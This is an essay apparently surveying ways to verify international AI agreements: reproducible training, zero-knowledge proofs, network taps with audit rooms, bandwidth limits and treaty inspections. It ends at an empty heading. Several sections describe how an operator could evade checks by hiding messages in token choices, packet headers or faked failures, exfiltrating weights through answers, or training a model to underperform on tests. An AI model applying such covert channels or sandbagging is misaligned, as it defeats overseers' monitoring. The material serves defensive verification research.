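Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, removed the differences between GPUs' results. They trained with more digits than the final result needed and rounded after each stage, which erases most small discrepancies. When a number is close to a rounding boundary, one GPU may still round up and another down, so the trainer records which way it rounded and the auditor rounds the same way. With this method they reproduced training exactly on three types of Nvidia GPU, for an image model with 23 million weights and a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. Because the results match exactly, an auditor can compare hashes and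 needs no tolerance. The auditor must still repeat the training, and nobody knows how much the method would slow a run with thousands of chips.

The problem looks easier for inference. Baker and colleagues think developers can control the hardware's randomness with little overhead. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) goes further by doing a model's arithmetic in whole numbers. Adding whole numbers gives the same total in any order, so every machine produces the same answer. But this changes the model slightly. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, picked the same most likely next token as the original 86 percent of the time. On standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 2 percentage points of the originals. A company using this method would have to give its customers the whole-number version.

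### Turning a computation into equations

Solberg's real purpose was to make the model's work provable. Such a cryptographic proof might show that an answer came from a particular committed model. Or it might show that the declared training procedure produced certain weights from a committed dataset, as *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes. The prover writes the computation as a huge set of equations, including one for each multiplication in the model that links a weight, an input and a result. Steps that are hard to write this way become lookups in a table of permitted inputs and outputs. The prover commits to all the values and then has to show that the equations hold.

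Checking billions of equations one at a time would be as much work as running the model. Most large provers avoid this with a protocol called sumcheck. Suppose the prover has committed to the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 7 and claims that they add up to 17. The first two add up to 8 and the last two to 9, so the prover sends the line

g(X) = 8 + X

which equals 8 when X is 0 and 9 when X is 1. The verifier confirms that 8 + 9 = 17, then picks a random number, say 10, and asks the prover to justify g(10) = 18. To do so, the prover combines the two pairs in the same proportion:

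3 + 10 × (2 − 3) = −7 and 5 + 10 × (7 − 5) = 25

These do add up to 18. This round has reduced a claim about four numbers to a claim about two. Another round reduces it to a claim about one number, which the verifier checks against the commitment.

Suppose the prover lies and claims a total of 20. It has to send a line different from the true one, such as 8 + 4X, which gives 48 at X = 10 instead of 18. Two different lines cross at most once, so if the verifier picks X from billions of numbers, the false line will almost certainly give the wrong value there. The prover then has another false claim to defend in the next round, and the last false claim contradicts the commitment. Each round halves the list, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds.

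The numbers exchanged in these rounds reveal a little about the hidden values. A zero-knowledge proof prevents this with random masks. Solberg's main proof doesn't use masks, so he recommends it only for models whose weights are already public. He estimates that using it on a secret model would leak the weights after about 20,000 proofs.

The prover needs most of the computing resources. Xia, Xu and Wang explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) that AI chips are fast because they use low-precision arithmetic, but proofs need exact arithmetic on much larger numbers. The prover must also account for every intermediate value. Proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on a model with 7 billion weights uses about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The work fits on one GPU only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

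### What it costs to prove an answer

In 2025, Baker and colleagues estimated that a zero-knowledge proof took about 500,000 times as much computation as running the model. Their estimate used zkLLM, a proof system from 2024, which needed 803 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. They treated this as the time to prove one token and compared it with the same type of GPU's normal speed of 668 tokens per second.

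This estimate was probably much too high, even for 2024. Xia and colleagues report that the 803 seconds covered a pass over 2,048 tokens. One such pass can check a complete answer, because the model makes a prediction at every position. The pass takes about 5 × 10^13 FLOP, which that GPU could perform in under half a second at 40 percent of its full speed. The proof therefore took roughly 2,000 times as long as the computation.

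The cost has since fallen sharply. Solberg produced a proof for a 4,096-token sequence from Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Across the models he tested, proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens with his own software, and he estimates that proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. The proofs are large, at 106 to 477 mebibytes, and checking one takes 19 to 56 seconds on a single processor core. Solberg published the code, so others can test his figures.

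The largest model in these results is Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion weights but uses only about 16 billion for each token. Solberg describes FlashProve, a system from the AI company Anthropic that proves the model's inference while hiding the weights. On one H100, FlashProve processes about 111 tokens per second in batches, over 40 times zkLLM's rate on an older GPU. By default, each proof covers one new token after up to 1,024 tokens of text, so it certifies much less of an answer than Solberg's does.

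*NanoZK* (2026) describes a system that proves each layer of a model separately, so many machines can work on one proof at the same time. Adding GPUs can therefore shorten the wait for a proof, but it doesn't reduce the total amount of work.

No company would prove every answer at 41 to 50 times the normal cost, but a verifier needs proofs for only a random sample. Suppose a company must serve one approved model but secretly uses another for 1 percent of its answers. If the company has committed to all its answers and the verifier then picks 300 at random, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one will fail the check. At Solberg's price, 300 proofs would cost about $19. A version that hid the weights might cost more, but the estimate of enormous costs no longer applies to spot checks of inference.

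Other methods need far less computation but reveal more of the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the developer commits to every intermediate value, then reveals only the values and weights along a path through the network. For a model with 7 billion weights, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof. But each check exposes a small part of the model, so a verifier who made many checks would learn more and more of its weights.

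Baker and colleagues also said that existing zero-knowledge systems did not hide a model's architecture, meaning its layers and how they connect. That still seems to be true. Solberg describes FlashProve as hiding the weights, and Maverick's architecture was already public. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the auditor has to know the architecture before the proof begins. The verifier needs to know which equations it is checking, and those depend on the architecture. In principle, a prover could hide the architecture by showing that a general-purpose machine ran a secret program, but the proof would take even more computation. Zero-knowledge proofs therefore answer the secrets claim for weights and data but not for architecture, which companies often treat as highly sensitive.

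### Proving a whole training run

Training is much harder to prove than inference. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, points out that training takes far longer and often involves randomness, and that each step depends on the one before. Each step also includes the calculations that adjust the weights, which inference does not need. Liang and colleagues report that Kaizen, a 2024 system, took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an old image-recognition network. They call proving a large language model's full training "prohibitively expensive."

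The best results for large models come from fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. Xia and colleagues list a system that proves one step of this fine-tuning, for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, in 122 to 249 seconds, about 1,000 times as long as the step takes to run. At that rate, proving a training run of 10^24 FLOP, which takes a thousand H100s a month, would take a million H100s a month. Full training changes every weight, so the real figure would probably be higher. Even if someone reduced the overhead to Solberg's best figure for inference, the proof would need about 41,000 H100s for a month.

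Sampling helps less here. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes some older systems that prove only randomly chosen parts of training. If proving a step takes 1,000 times as much computation as running it, proving 300 steps of a million-step run would add 30 percent to the total, which a government might accept. But the developer would have to commit to the weights after every step, before knowing which steps the verifier would choose, and cheating confined to fewer than 1 percent of the steps would often go undetected.

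Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving a model's test score instead. The developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses the test questions, and the developer proves the model's score without revealing its weights. Because the commitment comes first, the developer cannot train the model on the questions. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, though these times do not cover a complete proof.

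This could help enforce a rule about what a model can do, such as a limit on its score in a test of weapons knowledge. It cannot enforce a limit on training computation, because a score does not show how much computation the training used. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the test, or commit to a weak model and use a stronger one. Proofs that the developer runs the model it committed to would help expose a swap, but not a model trained to do badly.

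### Who learns what

The methods differ in what they expose and in whom the developer has to trust.

| Method | What the verifier sees | What the two sides must trust | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip fingerprints with inspections | Hashes, and test results from a shared cluster | Chip firmware, the chip register and the cluster | Design on paper |
| Re-running a training transcript | Data, code and weights, unless the test takes place in a shared cluster | The verifier's discretion, or the cluster | Laboratory demonstration |
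| Revealing a path through the network | A small part of the weights and intermediate values | The cryptography and the sampling | Laboratory demonstration |
| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | The architecture, but not the weights | The cryptography and the proof software | Working prototype |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | The architecture, but not the weights or data | The cryptography and the proof software | Laboratory demonstration, for fine-tuning and small networks |

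Unlike attestation, zero-knowledge proofs do not depend on the chip maker. A Chinese official could check a proof from an American company without trusting Nvidia. If the company published the proof, a newspaper or a civil-liberties group could check it too. However, a mistake in the software could let a false proof pass. Solberg notes that Anthropic had a computer check the mathematical argument behind FlashProve line by line, but only tested the programs that carry it out.

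Proofs and transcripts cover only declared compute. Shavit's fingerprints would also catch an undeclared run if it used monitored chips. Without new firmware, a verifier would have to account for all the work in the building from outside the chips, for example by recording network traffic and recomputing a sample of it. No method in the table would detect a run on chips that the verifier doesn't know about.

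## Checking a data center through its network traffic

The results of secret AI work, whether a trained model or its answers, are of little use until they leave the data center, so a verifier who cannot trust the chips could monitor the network cables instead. Naci Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, set out the fullest design of this kind in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* (June 2026). It works with existing AI chips and assumes that the prover is a government colluding with its own companies to cheat, and that the verifier is a rival government trying to steal their secrets.

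A state that cheats while pretending to comply has to escape detection every time, so Cankaya relies on random checks and several imperfect layers of defense.

### From the cable to the audit room

The system works as follows.

1. Guards, cameras and radio sensors ensure that a group of AI servers can reach the outside world only through monitored cables. For inference, the group can be as small as a few hundred chips.
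2. A network tap, which is a device that copies passing traffic, computes a hash of each batch of data going in or out. It sends the verifier only the hashes.
3. The prover keeps the data behind the hashes and writes a list of what it claims the data was, such as a user's prompt and the model's answer.
4. The verifier later picks hashes at random. The prover must enter the matching data into an isolated audit room, along with the model and settings it used.
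5. Computers in the room check the data against the hashes, run the declared model on the same inputs and compare the outputs. They can also check whether the model was on an approved list.
6. If the computers agree with one another, they release a short verdict in a format both sides have accepted in advance.

A prover who cannot produce data that matches a hash fails the check outright. If the data matches but rerunning the model in the room gives a different output, either the declaration was false or something broke, and somebody has to investigate.

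The audit room would normally be inside the prover's own data center, so secrets would not leave the site even in encrypted form. It would contain at least three small clusters from separate supply chains. The prover, the verifier and a third party would each trust a different one. All the clusters would have to produce the same verdict before it could leave the room. A dishonest prover could therefore block an unfavorable verdict by making its own cluster produce a different one, but the mismatch would start an investigation.

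The verifier receives the hashes, the times they arrived, the verdicts and any labels the prover chooses to share. It cannot tell from a hash whether the traffic was a conversation or a software update. The prover sees everything the verifier receives, as well as its own data.

### Splitting the light

Each side has reason to distrust a tap supplied by the other in step 2. The verifier's tap would be a foreign device handling the prover's data in readable form, while the prover's tap could produce false hashes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that does not need a chip that both sides trust.

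The solution depends on optical splitters. In the simplest kind, the glass cores of two fibers touch, so light entering one continues down both. A splitter contains no software or circuits, and either side can examine it under a microscope. The verifier's device computes the hashes, and a splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the device sends. The prover computes the same hashes and would notice anything extra. The device might still signal through its timing or through slight changes in the light, so the prover's equipment receives and retransmits the hashes. Another splitter lets the verifier confirm that this equipment did not alter the hashes.

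The prover could also hide messages in its outgoing traffic. Each packet of data has a header with fields that the sender can fill almost freely, such as port numbers. The gateway overwrites these with random numbers. To generate each one, the prover and verifier both commit to a number before seeing the other's, so neither can control the result. They then reveal their numbers, and the gateway compares them digit by digit, writing 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. If the prover committed to 0110 and the verifier to 1010, the result is 1100. The gateway also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so the gaps between them carry very little information.

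### What an answer can hide

Even if the headers are clean, the prover can still hide a message in the model's answers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software then draws one at random. A prover who controls the draw could choose tokens that encode a message, such as part of a secret model's weights, in text that reads normally.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes to limit this hidden capacity. The verifier picks an output at random, and the prover must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well. The better the prediction, the less room the output has for the results of undeclared work. The paper gives three ways to recompute without exposing secrets:

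- The prover repeats the work on its own computers inside an enclosure that the verifier controls.
- The verifier repeats it inside an enclosure that the prover controls.
- The prover supplies a zero-knowledge proof, and nobody needs an enclosure.

The principle is easiest to see by counting acceptable tokens. If the verifier would accept any of k tokens at some point in an answer, the operator can send log₂ k bits by choosing among them. That is 1 bit for two tokens, 2 bits for four, and nothing if only one token is acceptable. For an answer of T tokens, the limit is

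C = log₂ k₁ + log₂ k₂ + … + log₂ k_T

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses a bound of this kind against an intruder who smuggles a company's weights out through its model's answers. The verifier knows the seed, the number that determines the random draws, so it can repeat the draws and has to tolerate only the small differences between honest runs.

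They tested open models with 3 to 30 billion weights. On the largest, a Qwen model, their check cut the hidden capacity to less than 0.5 percent of the maximum, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent. The model chooses each token from about 152,000 options, so the maximum is about 17 bits per token. Cankaya and colleagues put the remaining capacity at roughly 0.1 bit per token.

That is still a lot for a large data center. Cankaya and colleagues consider 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, with the prover in control of every answer:

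200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

A model that fills one terabyte could leave in 2.3 days. Without any check, it would take about 20 minutes.

By the same arithmetic, this bound would not close the gap that attestation leaves when an operator diverts 1 percent of 10,000 chips to a secret run of 10^24 FLOP. Such a run might produce a model with about 90 billion weights, which take up 180 gigabytes at two bytes each. The operator could send the weights out through the answers from all 10,000 chips in about eight days.

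Exact recomputation would lower the bound to zero, because the verifier would know the one correct token at each point, making k equal to 1. Cankaya's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes software that predicts the exact outputs of several Nvidia chips, including the A100 and H100, by imitating how they round numbers. To make this possible, the prover has to record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips and how many requests it processed together. Only the last of these changes during normal service. The demonstration used a model with only 4 billion weights, and Cankaya had not yet tried to make the software efficient.

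Even then, the prover could send a little information by choosing when its hardware appears to fail. Cankaya and colleagues expect about 96 real failures a day among 200,000 chips. If each failure cuts off an answer at one of 8,000 possible points, it can carry 13 bits, for a total of about 1,250 bits a day. At that rate, a page of text would take about two weeks to send, and a one-terabyte model more than 17 million years. The gateway could therefore stop a prover from smuggling out a model, but not from learning the answer to a short question.

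### Work that stays inside

A tap on the outside cables makes the results of hidden work hard to remove from the data center, but it doesn't prevent the work. A state could train a forbidden model, keep it inside the data center, then quit the agreement and take the model out.

Matching outputs do not prove that the chips did the declared work. Baker and colleagues warn that a prover could declare inference whose outputs it can predict without running the whole model. For example, a company that has already answered a question could resend the stored answer and claim to have computed it twice, freeing chips for other work.

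Power readings might help expose such chips. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on the hidden computing that a given power record allows, but leaves open how well such measurements work against an operator trying to defeat them.

Cankaya suggests memory wipes as an optional addition. The verifier fills all of a machine's memory with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it under a strict time limit. If the machine returns the correct data in time, it has no room left for a hidden model. He estimates that wiping the working memory of a whole group of servers would take tens of minutes, and wiping their solid-state drives hours.

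### Allowing inference but not training

Scher and Thiergart discussed the simpler method of limiting how fast groups of chips can exchange data. In ordinary large-scale training, thousands of chips constantly share adjustments to the model's weights, while a finished model can run on a much smaller group that takes in prompts and sends out text. A suitable limit would therefore allow inference but make a large training run very slow. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* supports this assumption with simple experiments and public evidence about the networks AI companies use.

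*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that, with a year's preparation, governments could have limiters in place that restrict connections to as little as 100 kilobits per second. If two groups of chips had to exchange a two-byte adjustment for each of 10^12 weights, a single exchange of 1.6 × 10^13 bits would take about five years at that speed. The same connection could carry nearly 6,000 tokens of text per second if the service sent only the tokens.

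The main threat to this method is distributed training that needs less communication. If developers could compress the adjustments a thousandfold, the exchange would take about two days. That is still far too slow for a run with many thousands of steps, but a verifier with a looser limit would have less room for error.

Reinforcement learning is harder to stop, because chips that produce practice answers are doing inference and need only an occasional copy of the new weights. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers developers who secretly produce these answers on monitored chips. The developers might have to send some of the answers through the verifier's taps, even though the answers do not match what the approved model would write. The essay concludes that existing inference checks probably tolerate enough mismatch for these answers to pass.

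The essay suggests that stronger measures could probably delay developers by at least a year if governments acted early enough. One is to require proof that chips spend more than 95 percent of their computation on known work. Another is to wipe memory every few minutes, so that new weights never finish arriving. Cankaya estimates that a full wipe takes longer than a few minutes, so this would need faster equipment or a partial wipe.

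Two other proposals build on the difference between training and inference. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* argues that inference naturally divides into separate compartments, while frontier training cannot, and offers protocols for checking compartmentalization without exposing a developer's secrets. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* would divide a data center into small groups of chips and slow the traffic between them, to make it uneconomic to train a model ten or more times the size of today's largest. Lucid presents this as a first stage before taps with recomputation.

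### A facility that two rivals could share

Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reached similar ideas by studying treaties. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), they examined five families of possible agreements and found that several resemble past agreements on sensitive information and dual-use technology. They estimate that verification could be possible within a few years, given serious effort. Their designs include a digital perimeter, which commits to the traffic of a whole cluster, and a mutually verified data center, which both states check so that both can accept its reports.

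Cankaya requires that governments be able to install the equipment in weeks or months, but he does not predict that the design will meet this requirement. He also treats a shared facility outside the prover's control only as an alternative to audit rooms at each site. A shared facility would leave fewer places to guard against leaks, but the prover would have to send its secrets there, whereas audit rooms would keep them inside each data center.

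Leaks matter most in the audit room, because the verifier's machines there work directly on the prover's weights and customer data. Leaking a few kilobits a day may be tolerable at the gateway, where the danger is a whole model getting out. In the audit room, Cankaya thinks even a few bits could matter, since one bit can answer a yes-or-no question about a rival's weapons research. The verifier's machine could send that bit by deliberately disagreeing with the others, so the two sides would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate. He has not settled who could safely install the machines or supply their power, and power lines can carry hidden signals.

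Nuclear arms control provides a partial precedent. Researchers built systems, CIVET and TRIS, that analyze radiation from a warhead behind a barrier and show inspectors only whether the warhead passed. But those devices perform one narrow measurement. An AI audit room has to run large models and accept new software as the rules change, which gives an attacker many more opportunities.

To reduce that risk, Cankaya would separate the fast computers from the ones that have to be secure. A small, simple device gives an ordinary AI server the inputs but not the prover's claimed output. The server runs the computation and returns its result, which the device compares with the claimed output. A compromised server cannot copy the claimed output because it never receives it.

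False alarms could also damage trust. If the 0.01 percent rate that Rinberg and colleagues measured applies to each token, an honest answer of 1,000 tokens has about a 10 percent chance of containing at least one suspicious-looking token. A commenter on LessWrong argued that the false alarm rate limits what any investigation could prove, so it is more than a political problem to settle later. Exact recomputation would remove most of the ambiguity, though a cosmic ray or a software bug could still make an honest answer fail the check.

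### Prices and prototypes

Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps on a data center's outside connections would cost less than 0.01 percent of the data center's price, or under $1 million for a $10 billion data center. Taps on the much faster connections between chips would cost about 0.2 to 1.5 percent, or $20 million to $150 million, and would probably have to record random samples of the traffic. A verifier might need these internal taps to examine a permitted training run, because the most informative traffic in training never leaves the building. These figures do not include the guards or the audit rooms.

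The prover also has to store the records. In the example with 200,000 chips, each token is sent with about 200 bytes of overhead, so a day's answers would fill about 7 petabytes before compression. Cankaya and colleagues consider the cost of this storage negligible compared with that of the data center.

The gateway would delay traffic by 10 to 100 milliseconds, which few chatbot users would notice. The same delay on the connections between chips would seriously slow training, so the designers do not propose cleaning traffic there.

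Network taps are in commercial use. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse uses 60 devices to copy and time-stamp traffic in Frankfurt. Researchers at Rice University used a programmable switch to build a working prototype of a device that cleans headers and timing. But these devices have a single owner who trusts them. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated part of their gateway in software at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical data-center connection carries 100 gigabits per second. They think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

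Amodo has compared kinds of network tap for reliability, delay and signal loss. It is also studying whether passive splitters work on the fastest connections, since each split weakens the light, and has run early memory-wiping experiments. Exact recomputation and recomputation that limits hidden messages have been demonstrated in the laboratory. The complete gateway, the audit room and the mutually verified data center are still only designs.

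### Who could read the conversations

These measures protect companies' and states' secrets from the verifier, but they don't protect the people whose conversations pass through the taps in the same way. The gateway would usually sit behind the point where the data center decrypts messages arriving from the internet, so the company would already have the readable text. If the data center also encrypts its internal traffic, the company would store the keys with the records so that the audit room could decrypt the records later.

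Anyone who obtains the records and any decryption keys can read the conversations, including the company, a thief who breaks in, and a government that can compel the company to hand them over. The foreign verifier would receive only hashes, although its machines in the audit room would process the conversations it selected.

Very few conversations would reach that room. Cankaya assumes that 200,000 chips handle about 17 billion requests a day. If the verifier checked 3,000 of them, any particular request would have about a one in 5.7 million chance of being picked. The larger danger to privacy is the archive, because it contains everyone's conversations.

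Besides checking which model ran, Cankaya wants the system to be able to enforce rules about how people use AI, such as bans on fraud, covert influence campaigns or help with weapons. AI inspectors in the audit room would read and judge the sampled conversations. The verdict might contain only the hash of a suspicious conversation, but the company could look up the text, and its own government could demand it. Cankaya also likes that inspectors could search old records with better software. But a later government could search the same records for opinions that nobody had forbidden when people expressed them.

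Such an archive would also conflict with private AI services like Apple's, which promise that not even the company can read a request. A treaty could reduce the harm by requiring the verifier to make its challenges within a day and the company to delete the records afterward. The verifier could not then go back and look for cheating it had missed.

Bandwidth limits avoid this problem because they measure how much data passes without requiring anyone to keep it. However, they are less effective at preventing reinforcement learning, so governments that wanted to stop this training while letting the public keep using AI might have to choose between a less reliable ban and keeping a record of what people ask AI.

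## Inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers

Inspectors can count the chips in a data center without new hardware or an archive of what people ask AI. But inspections come closest to what people imagine as "enforcement", because foreign officials would walk through a company's buildings and question its staff. How intrusive this is depends on the rules the inspectors work under.

### What inspectors would be allowed to do

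*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out unusually detailed rules for MIRI's proposed treaty. Within 120 days, governments would have to bring every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, into a declared facility. Large data centers could stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely. Each government would submit a register of locations, chip types, serial numbers and connections, update it every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until its owner had destroyed it under supervision, so nobody could explain a missing chip by saying it had failed.

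Declared sites would be monitored continuously by inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power and heat. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Military and intelligence sites could rely more on automatic equipment and admit fewer foreign visitors.

A government with credible evidence against a suspected site would ask the treaty's Executive Council for a challenge inspection. If the council agreed, the host would have 24 hours to open the site. In the meantime, foreign officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The host could erase files in a day, but could hardly remove thousands of servers unnoticed. Both the host and the accuser would have to approve the inspectors, who could report only what was relevant to the treaty. No country would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections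 a year.

The weak point is that the council's vote has to be unanimous. Its first members would be the United States and China, so as drafted either could apparently block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's executive council vote to stop it.

The confidentiality rules also have a gap, because the treaty's technical body would have to give the US and Chinese governments everything it received, unfiltered. The rules might protect a French company's secrets from the public, but the two governments best able to use those secrets would still receive them.

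### One visit to a declared data center

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists what inspectors could check in a data center. Baker and colleagues add practices from nuclear inspections. Together these suggest how a visit might go at a site that has declared 10,000 H100s.

1. The inspectors arrive and the owner's representatives stay with them throughout. They compare the building with its plans and look for hidden rooms, unmetered power cables and backup generators.
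2. They pick chips at random from the register, check the serial numbers and look for tampering.
3. They check the numbered seals from the last visit, which show whether anyone has opened the equipment, and attach new ones where needed.
4. They examine the camera recordings and power readings on site, under the owner's supervision.
5. They read the chips' activity logs and the records of any large training runs.
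6. They report whether what they found matches the declaration.

If the owner had removed 200 of the 10,000 chips, checking 150 at random would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. But a sample drawn from the register cannot include chips the owner never listed, so the search for hidden rooms and cables matters as much as the count.

The inspectors would learn more than whether the site complied:

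- **The operator:** They would see how many chips it has, how it connects them, how often they fail and how well it guards the building. A rival state could also work out how quickly the country can mobilize computing power and where the bottlenecks are.
- **The customers:** The logs could show which programs ran, when and for how long, and perhaps for whom. The record of a training run could expose the customer's code and data.
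- **The staff:** Cameras would record faces and working hours, and inspectors would learn the names of the people they met.

Step 5 exposes most of the commercial secrets. It could take place in an isolated audit room, like the one Cankaya proposes, that releases only a verdict. Under a complete halt, the inspectors could skip this step because a switched-off data center would have no work to inspect. Intact seals and a power reading near zero would give them most of the evidence they needed. A strict ban could therefore protect companies' secrets better than a limit that lets most work continue, though the companies would lose the use of their chips.

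Such a visit hardly involves the general public. Scher and colleagues point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, and that American meat companies cannot slaughter animals unless government inspectors are present. Few people would call either arrangement a police state. The main difference under a treaty is that some of the inspectors would work for a rival government.

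### Three visits or seven

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article for the security website War on the Rocks, describes an earlier dispute between rival governments over inspections. In early 1963, during negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the site, where they could also spy.

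The two governments were arguing about how much doubt they would accept, and neither based its number on seismology. If there were 100 suspicious tremors in a year and one was a bomb, three random visits would have a 3 percent chance of finding it, and seven would have a 7 percent chance. The governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year left underground tests legal.

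When Washington and Moscow began to limit their nuclear arms in the early 1970s, they relied on satellites and other ways of watching from outside, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Inspectors came later. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let them stay at the gates of former missile factories for 13 years, where they could weigh and sometimes x-ray departing vehicles but could not enter the factories. START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, led to hundreds of inspections in its first few years. Its successor, New START, allowed 18 inspections a year for tasks such as counting the warheads on a missile.

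Rivals have accepted visits when the inspectors were counting large, distinctive objects by an agreed procedure. But a quota that suits missile bases would be too small for data centers. If a country had 360 declared sites, 18 visits a year would reach each one about once every 20 years. Seals and cameras would have to monitor the sites between visits, as they do for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities.

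Data centers are also harder to judge by looking. Daley borrows a comparison from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. A missile silo is easy to recognize, while a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of unrelated trade secrets. Partly for that reason, the treaty banning biological weapons still has no permanent inspection system. American drug companies lobbied against one in the 1990s. A large AI data center is as conspicuous from the outside as a silo, but the computers inside, like a fermenter, have both harmless and dangerous uses, and inspecting them could expose unrelated trade secrets.

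NIPP (2026), an American defense-policy think tank, argues that arms control's method of counting and capping weapons does not fit a general-purpose technology. That is a fair objection to treating AI itself as a weapon, but inspectors would count chips, which are physical objects. The difficulty is that counting them does not reveal what they are doing.

States' willingness to accept verification may be a bigger obstacle. Mauricio Baker's earlier study, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), found that verifying nuclear and AI agreements were plausibly similar problems. It also found that states would probably tolerate only less burdensome verification for AI because they gave its security risks a relatively low priority, though this could change as the risks became more pressing.

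### Does more assurance always expose more secrets?

Daley argues that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. A state that fears spying limits what inspectors may see, which leaves its rival with more doubt. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country use that doubt to demand stronger proof, which requires more access and increases the fear of spying. AI speeds up this cycle, because software that can spot a forbidden training run can also find secrets in harmless-looking records, including those inspectors collected years earlier. For example, a series of signed reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments.

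If FlexHEGs and zero-knowledge proofs worked, they could make a verifier more certain about declared work without exposing more of it. Daley accepts that a zero-knowledge protocol can limit what its own messages reveal, so his cycle is not inevitable inside a declared data center.

His other points are stronger. Location checks reveal when chips go offline, even if the work done on them stays hidden. No proof covers an undeclared building, so inspectors have to go in, and they may find a secret weapons laboratory unrelated to AI. Most of the privacy-protecting technology is also unfinished, and inspectors would have to do its job until it is ready. An agreement made soon would therefore expose the most secrets in its first years, when the two sides trusted each other least.

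People also have to judge how much doubt is acceptable, which no instrument can measure. Opponents of a nuclear test ban pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was true, but nobody knew how practical it was, and each side chose the assumptions that suited it. An opponent of an AI agreement could likewise cite the tiny daily leak from Cankaya's network gateway as proof of failure, although the leak is far too slow to smuggle out a model.

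Daley recommends that the two sides test verification equipment together before their positions harden, and measure what it leaks as well as what it detects. An international group of scientists did similar work for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades. Daley expects such measures to slow the cycle without ending it. The START inspections show that rivals can sometimes find a level of access both can accept. However, those rivals had accepted rough parity, and a government that expects to win an AI race has less reason to reveal anything.

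### Six layers, three of them human

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification rather than depending on any one source of evidence. Each layer could in principle verify compliance on its own if states fully developed it.

| Layer | Source of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip's own record of its work | Insecure chips may need replacing |
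| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Physical signs of how much computing took place | Imprecise, and needs separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programs | What employees choose to report | The people involved may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | What employees say when asked | They may lie convincingly |
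| National intelligence | What spies and intercepted messages reveal | Other countries cannot easily check it |

If each of the six layers had a 50 percent chance of missing a violation, independently of the others, all six would miss it only 1.6 percent of the time. Real layers would be less independent, since a small, loyal team could defeat both the whistleblower program and the interviews. But getting past the technical layers also requires someone to tamper with the chips, and that person may talk.

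Baker and colleagues list inspections of suspected sites, along with cameras and satellite images, among 15 supplementary methods rather than the six layers. Their reason is that a state could hide a data center well enough that nobody would know where to send inspectors. The technical layers would still need visits, for example to read the sensors.

The human layers work best when a violation involves many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. If 287 people each had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it would be 94 percent. With 20 people, it would be 18 percent. As AI takes over more of the engineering, a forbidden project may need fewer people, which would weaken these layers.

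### Protecting a whistleblower from the state

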